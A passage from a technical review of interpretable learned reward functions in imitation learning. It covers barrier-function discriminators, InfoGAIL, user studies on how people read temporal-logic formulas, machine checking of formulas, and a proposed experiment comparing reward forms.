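|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 1 | 0 |
| MPAIL | 0 | 6 |
| MPAIL with barrier function | 13 | 0 |

The barrier function prevented collisions in these trials, though with GAIL the car hardly ever reached the goal. With MPAIL, it improved both results.

Vishwakarma and colleagues call the learned functions highly interpretable, and the plots support that claim for this task. The plot of h shows a visible boundary between safe and unsafe regions, including an unsafe region around a wall that was not there during training. The function can be plotted this way because the car's position has two coordinates. A robot with twelve motors could have the same kind of discriminator, but a two-dimensional plot could not show the whole function.

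### Why InfoGAIL doesn't make the reward readable

Li, Song and Ermon's *InfoGAIL* (2017) has the word "interpretable" in its full title, but it refers to something else. Experts often do the same task in different ways, such as overtaking on the left or on the right, and ordinary GAIL doesn't label these variations. InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a code c chosen at random. Another network, Q, tries to guess the code from the behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus for behaviour that makes the guess easy:

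```
bonus  =  λ · log Q(c | behaviour)
```

The logarithm is −0.11 if Q gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if Q gives it 0.5. The policy therefore benefits from making each code produce a recognisably different behaviour. In a driving simulator, the policy learned to overtake on the left under one code and on the right under another.

People can then choose a style by setting the code. This could help in cases like Liu and colleagues' robot, which always went to region B although the experts also used A. But the discriminator is still a neural network that scores states and actions, and the codes don't show what it rewards. Someone who knows that code 1 means "overtake on the left" still doesn't know how much the reward depends on the gap between the cars. The algorithm also doesn't name the codes, so a person has to watch the car to learn what each one does.

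### Probing compared with a formula

A formula has the advantage of describing the whole reward. The 12 terms for HalfCheetah are the entire reward, whereas the Klask sweep leaves almost every combination of inputs untested. But a complete description isn't always easier to understand. Michaud and colleagues' one-sentence account of the maze reward is clearer than the HalfCheetah formula, parts of which its own designers seem to have misread.

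Neither approach has reliably predicted behaviour. The Klask curve suggested that the robot would chase the ball, and the crosswalk formula contained an unintended incentive to reverse. An engineer can at least calculate which behaviour a short formula rewards most. With a network, it may be easier to train a policy and watch what it does.

Interpretable and neural rewards differ most when someone wants to check that a reward function always meets a requirement. A single hand-made image proved that the maze reward function could reward an agent that had reached nothing, but no number of successful tests could have proved that this would never happen. An algorithm can often check a formula or a reward machine for every case. Some networks allow proofs too. The positive weights in Wu and colleagues' second network guarantee that raising an input never lowers the output, but this guarantee doesn't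 extend to the reward that the network imitates.

An engineer can also edit a specific part of a formula, such as the weight on speed. Probing a neural reward mostly helps engineers decide what to add, as it did with Cassie's three extra terms. A preference is hard to remove even after probing reveals it. To stop the Klask reward from depending on the ball's distance, an engineer could subtract the curve that Sohm and colleagues measured, but the correction might be wrong in any situation that the sweep didn't cover.

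## Can people use these rewards? Experiments with readers

The crosswalk and HalfCheetah formulas showed that designers can misdescribe their own readable rewards, but not how often other people would misinterpret them. Researchers who call logical formulas interpretable have rarely tested this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the formulas. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of six papers, including the one in which Liu and colleagues use a formula as the discriminator.

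Both teams then ran experiments in which people judged whether a formula guaranteed a goal. Other researchers have asked people only what a formula means, and people struggled even with that.

### Reading a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied LTL, a relative of STL that has no clock times. They gave short formulas to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of systems. When translating formulas into English, the researchers got 15% wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong.

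One formula about a panel of coloured lights misled people in every group:

```
Red  =>  after(after(after(Red)))
```

"After" refers to the next step, and the arrow means "if ... then". The formula requires that if the red light is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Four researchers and twelve students read it as a rule for the whole sequence, so that *whenever* the light is on, it is on again three steps later. This sequence separates the two readings:

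| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | off | off | off |

The light is off at step 0, so the sequence satisfies the formula. Under the misreading, the sequence violates the formula because the light is on at step 1 and off at step 4. To express the rule that people had in mind, the formula needs an "always" in front. An engineer who made this mistake with a reward would think it enforced a rule throughout the run when it covered only the first step.

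The students' most common mistake was misreading "until". "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but about half of one group and 9 of the 11 students in another missed this. The learned formulas for the wheeled robot and the car don't use "until", so this mistake matters less for them.

People did much worse at writing formulas. Researchers got 28% wrong and both groups of students got 47% wrong. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", one answer was:

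```
eventually( Red and after(always(not Red)) )
```

If the light goes on, off, on and then stays off, the formula is true, because the light is on at the third step and never again. But it has been on twice. A correct version is:

```
eventually(Red)  and  always( Red => after(always(not Red)) )
```

The wrong answer comes from assuming that "eventually" means the first time the light comes on. Four of the researchers' answers and those of 15 students relied on this assumption. Editing a reward involves writing, so these error rates may be a better guide to editing than the ones for reading. They could also be too pessimistic, since an engineer could normally test a formula on examples.

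Replacing the symbols with English removes some of these problems and adds others. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well people understand requirements written in a restricted form of English, in which each sentence has an exact logical meaning. The 36 participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, decided whether timing diagrams satisfied a given sentence. Those without training in the language got 75% right and those with some training got 79%, where guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 99% for the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", to 53% for the hardest, which involved a time limit and the word "afterwards". The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so everyday accuracy could be higher.

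Some of the ambiguity was in the language itself. "R holds after at most 2 seconds" means that R must stay true from then on, but in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 2 seconds", S only has to be true for a moment. While preparing the survey, Henkel and colleagues noticed this inconsistency, an oversight made when the language was extended. Experience with formal logic correlated strongly with the score (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering had no clear effect.

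### Checking whether a formula guarantees a goal

Understanding each part of a formula isn't enough to tell what it allows. In an invented example, a robot starts at square (1,1) and has 30 steps to reach a goal at (5,1). A guard stands still at (3,1), and the robot loses if it comes within one square of the guard. Somebody proposes this formula:

```
eventually(0..30)( x = 5 and y = 1 )   and   eventually(0..30)( y ≥ 4 )
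```

The robot can go up to row 4, across, and down to the goal, which satisfies the formula and wins. A reader who thinks of this route may approve the formula. But the robot can also satisfy the formula and lose, by driving straight through the guard to the goal and going up to row 4 afterwards. Replacing the second clause with always(0..30)( x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 5 or y ≥ 3 ) keeps the robot away from the guard on every route.

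Siu and colleagues gave 62 people problems of this type, set in a game of capture the flag. The blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. For each of 30 formulas, people chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the formula wins (the formula is "valid"), some such plan loses, or no plan can satisfy the formula. They answered 45% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the formulas were valid.

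People read formulas presented as symbols, indented English or decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but neither the format nor the length of the formula (17 to 49 symbols) made a significant difference to their accuracy.

People more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but the correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. More education predicted better answers when Siu and colleagues controlled for the other factors, but its simple correlation with the score was not significant. Other differences between people must have been large, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 percentage points on 30 questions at 45% accuracy.

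People were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. When they reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues, they saw signs of the same bias, since students had more trouble with sequences that violated a formula than with sequences that satisfied it. Errors of this kind are the worst kind for anyone who wants to use a readable reward to catch mistakes.

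Hurley and colleagues tried to correct this by making people show their work. Their game was close to the example with the guard, and the formulas used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Each person judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also checked that each route satisfied the formula.

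| | Correct | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 |
| Drew routes | 66% ± 16 | 36 |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.45). The experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Hurley and colleagues analysed about 15 people per group after excluding eight who had given up, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of drawing routes with feedback runs from 6 points worse to 16 points better. The experiment also provides little evidence about who reads formulas well. Each person answered only ten questions, so scores would have a standard deviation of about 15 points even if everyone had equal ability, and the observed standard deviation was about the same.

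In the group that drew routes without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the formula. Drawing correct routes was associated with correct answers when the formula was valid, but with wrong answers when it was invalid. This makes sense because most faulty formulas also allow some winning routes. A person could follow the formula perfectly, draw three winning routes and never think of the route through the guard.

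### How far the results apply to learned rewards

The four studies asked different questions, and guessing would earn different scores on them:

| Study | Question | Guessing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenman and colleagues, researchers only | What does this formula mean? | near 0% | 85% |
| Henkel and colleagues | Does this behaviour satisfy this sentence? | 50% | 75% to 79% |
| Hurley and colleagues | Does every allowed plan win? | 50% | 65% |
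| Siu and colleagues | Does every allowed plan win, and if not, why? | 33% | 45% |

None of the experiments included a neural reward, so they can't show whether people understand formulas better or worse than networks. A fair comparison would let people probe a network, and we don't know how well they would score.

The formulas people read in these experiments were not learned from demonstrations, so the scores could understate or overstate how well people would read learned ones. Hurley and colleagues wrote their formulas in coordinates because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from the enemy" would have made the task trivial. Liu and colleagues' formula for the wheeled robot uses distances to named regions, which should make it easier to check. But learned formulas also contain odd thresholds and accidental clauses that a person wouldn't write. Siu told MIT News (2023) that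 the rules in his team's experiment were also much shorter than those in any real system.

The two validation studies tested whether people could check a formula and, to a limited extent, predict behaviour from it. People had to consider every plan that a formula allows, while a trained robot follows one policy, usually one with high robustness. The learned formula that omitted the obstacle would count as invalid in these experiments, yet the robot trained on it avoided the obstacle. A person could therefore fail the test and still predict the robot's behaviour correctly. None of the studies tested how a robot behaved after people edited its reward and it was retrained.

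Results about formulas also may not apply to automata or code. The closest evidence on automata comes from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which found that people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinates better with a new kind of summary than with a graph for each agent. Their ratings showed only a limited preference for the new summaries, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts. The graphs described policies, not rewards, so the result is only weak evidence about reward machines. But it is another reason not to rely on what people say they find easy, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred a format that didn't make them more accurate.

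### Letting a machine do the checking

One reply to these experiments is that people don't need to check formulas by eye. Engineers developed formal specifications for use with model checkers, programs that can prove facts about a system, and according to MIT News, their use as explanations for people is a by-product. A program searching for a route that satisfies the guard formula but still loses would soon find the one straight through the guard. If a program searched every possible route and found no such failure, that would prove a formula valid on this map. Programs can also check whether anything could satisfy a formula at all. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for STL formulas with bounded time windows.

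This is a strong argument for symbolic rewards, and poor scores from human readers don't weaken it. But a person still has to state the requirement. In the example, somebody has to tell the program that coming within one square of the guard counts as losing. Turning such requirements into logic is the task on which Greenman and colleagues found the most errors, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau* notes that it takes considerable skill in formal methods. Language models can help with the translation, but they make mistakes, so a person has to supervise them closely.

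The person must also think of the requirement. A checker won't test for the wheeled robot's obstacle unless the engineer knows to ask about it.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that machines and people could also share the work, though they didn't test the idea. A program could show people a varied set of plans that only just satisfy the formula, since these are likely to include the edge cases that people overlook. A person might not think of driving through the guard, but would recognise the problem at once on seeing the route. People would judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, which doesn't require any formal logic.

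### Shorter and weighted formulas

The experiments so far give little support to the idea that people would do better with simpler formulas. Siu and colleagues saw a slight, non-significant trend towards more errors on complex formulas, and Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect for formulas of 43 to 97 symbols. Much shorter formulas might still help.

*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) presents a method that produces such formulas. Each formula explains a policy that another algorithm has already trained, so it isn't a reward. But the method learns the formula much as a discriminator would, by separating 500 trajectories of the policy from 500 random ones. The formula has an "eventually" part for the task and an "always" part for the constraints, with weights that show how important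 each condition is. The method first drops conditions that hold about equally often in both sets of trajectories. It then trains the weights with a penalty for repeating conditions, and repeatedly deletes the smallest weights and retrains.

For a simulated robot arm that pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle, the result was:

```
eventually( block at target )
and  always( 0.41 · gripper at block   or   0.59 · block at target )
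```

Yuasa and colleagues measured the quality of such explanations with three scores, in addition to how well the formula classifies trajectories:

- **Conciseness** is the average of 1/m over the two parts, where m is the number of conditions in a part.
- **Consistency** is high if repeated training runs produce the same formula, ignoring the weights.
- **Strictness** rises with each "and" and falls with each "or", because a formula with many alternatives is easy to satisfy.

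The method generally beat earlier ones on these scores, with similar accuracy. But all three scores are calculated from the formulas, and no people took part. Yuasa and colleagues list user studies as future work.

The block-pushing formula shows why these scores can't replace readers. All ten training runs produced it, for a perfect consistency of 1, and it classified 99% of trajectories correctly. Yet it leaves out the rule against touching the obstacle, probably because the random trajectories seldom touched it. Liu and colleagues' formula had the same gap. Adding the missing rule to the "always" part would lower the conciseness from 0.75 to 0.67, so the score favours the incomplete explanation. (These values follow the published definition. Yuasa and colleagues report 0.42 for the formula, which is what one gets by adding one to each count of conditions.)

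The weights could also mislead people, because somebody who read "always" literally would expect a robot that never breaks the rule. Ordinary robustness is the worst margin over all steps, but the weighted version is an average that gives the worst margins more weight. Suppose a robot keeps a rule with a margin of 0.5 on 190 steps and breaks it by 0.1 on the other 10. The ordinary robustness of "always" is −0.1, which means the robot violated the rule. With the settings Yuasa and colleagues used, the weighted version gives about +0.41, which suggests the robot kept the rule comfortably.

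### An experiment to compare the forms

A direct comparison would have to separate the form of a reward from its content. If people understood a learned formula better than a learned network, the reason might be that the formula rewards something simpler. The first part of the experiment could use the same reward in every form. Researchers would write a reward for the key-and-door task as a formula, build a reward machine and a program that give the same rewards, and train a network to copy them as closely as possible. All four would receive the same named inputs and the same memory of past events. In the second part, people would work with rewards that an algorithm had learned in each form from the same demonstrations.

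The researchers would assign people at random to one form. Those with the network would get a tool that computes its reward for any trajectory and plots how the reward changes with each input. The other groups should have the tool as well, so that only the form differs. One more group would see just the demonstrations, because people may be able to guess most of the answers from those. Everybody would have the same amount of time and answer questions on all four senses of "interpretable":

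| Sense | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Say which of two trajectories earns more reward | share correct |
| Predict | Say which of two videos shows a robot trained on this reward | share correct |
| Check | Say whether a robot can earn the reward without the key, and if so, draw how | share correct, separately for sound and faulty rewards |
| Edit | Make the robot stay a metre away from the stairwell | whether a retrained robot does so, and what else changes |

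Half of the rewards in the checking task should contain a fault, such as a missing obstacle. Scoring sound and faulty rewards separately would help identify readers who approve everything. Another group could be given a formula and a program that searches for counterexamples, to test whether machine checking helps.

Recent studies of explanations for trained agents have used parts of this design. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not as they tried to identify the causes of an agent's failures. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had 29 people predict an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. That order makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, so random assignment would be better here.

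The experiment would need more people than Hurley and colleagues had. If scores vary as much as in the two validation studies, where the standard deviation was 15 to 20 points, each group would need about 35 to 63 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two forms. For the editing task, the researchers would also have to train several robots on each edited reward, since one robot might avoid the stairwell by luck.
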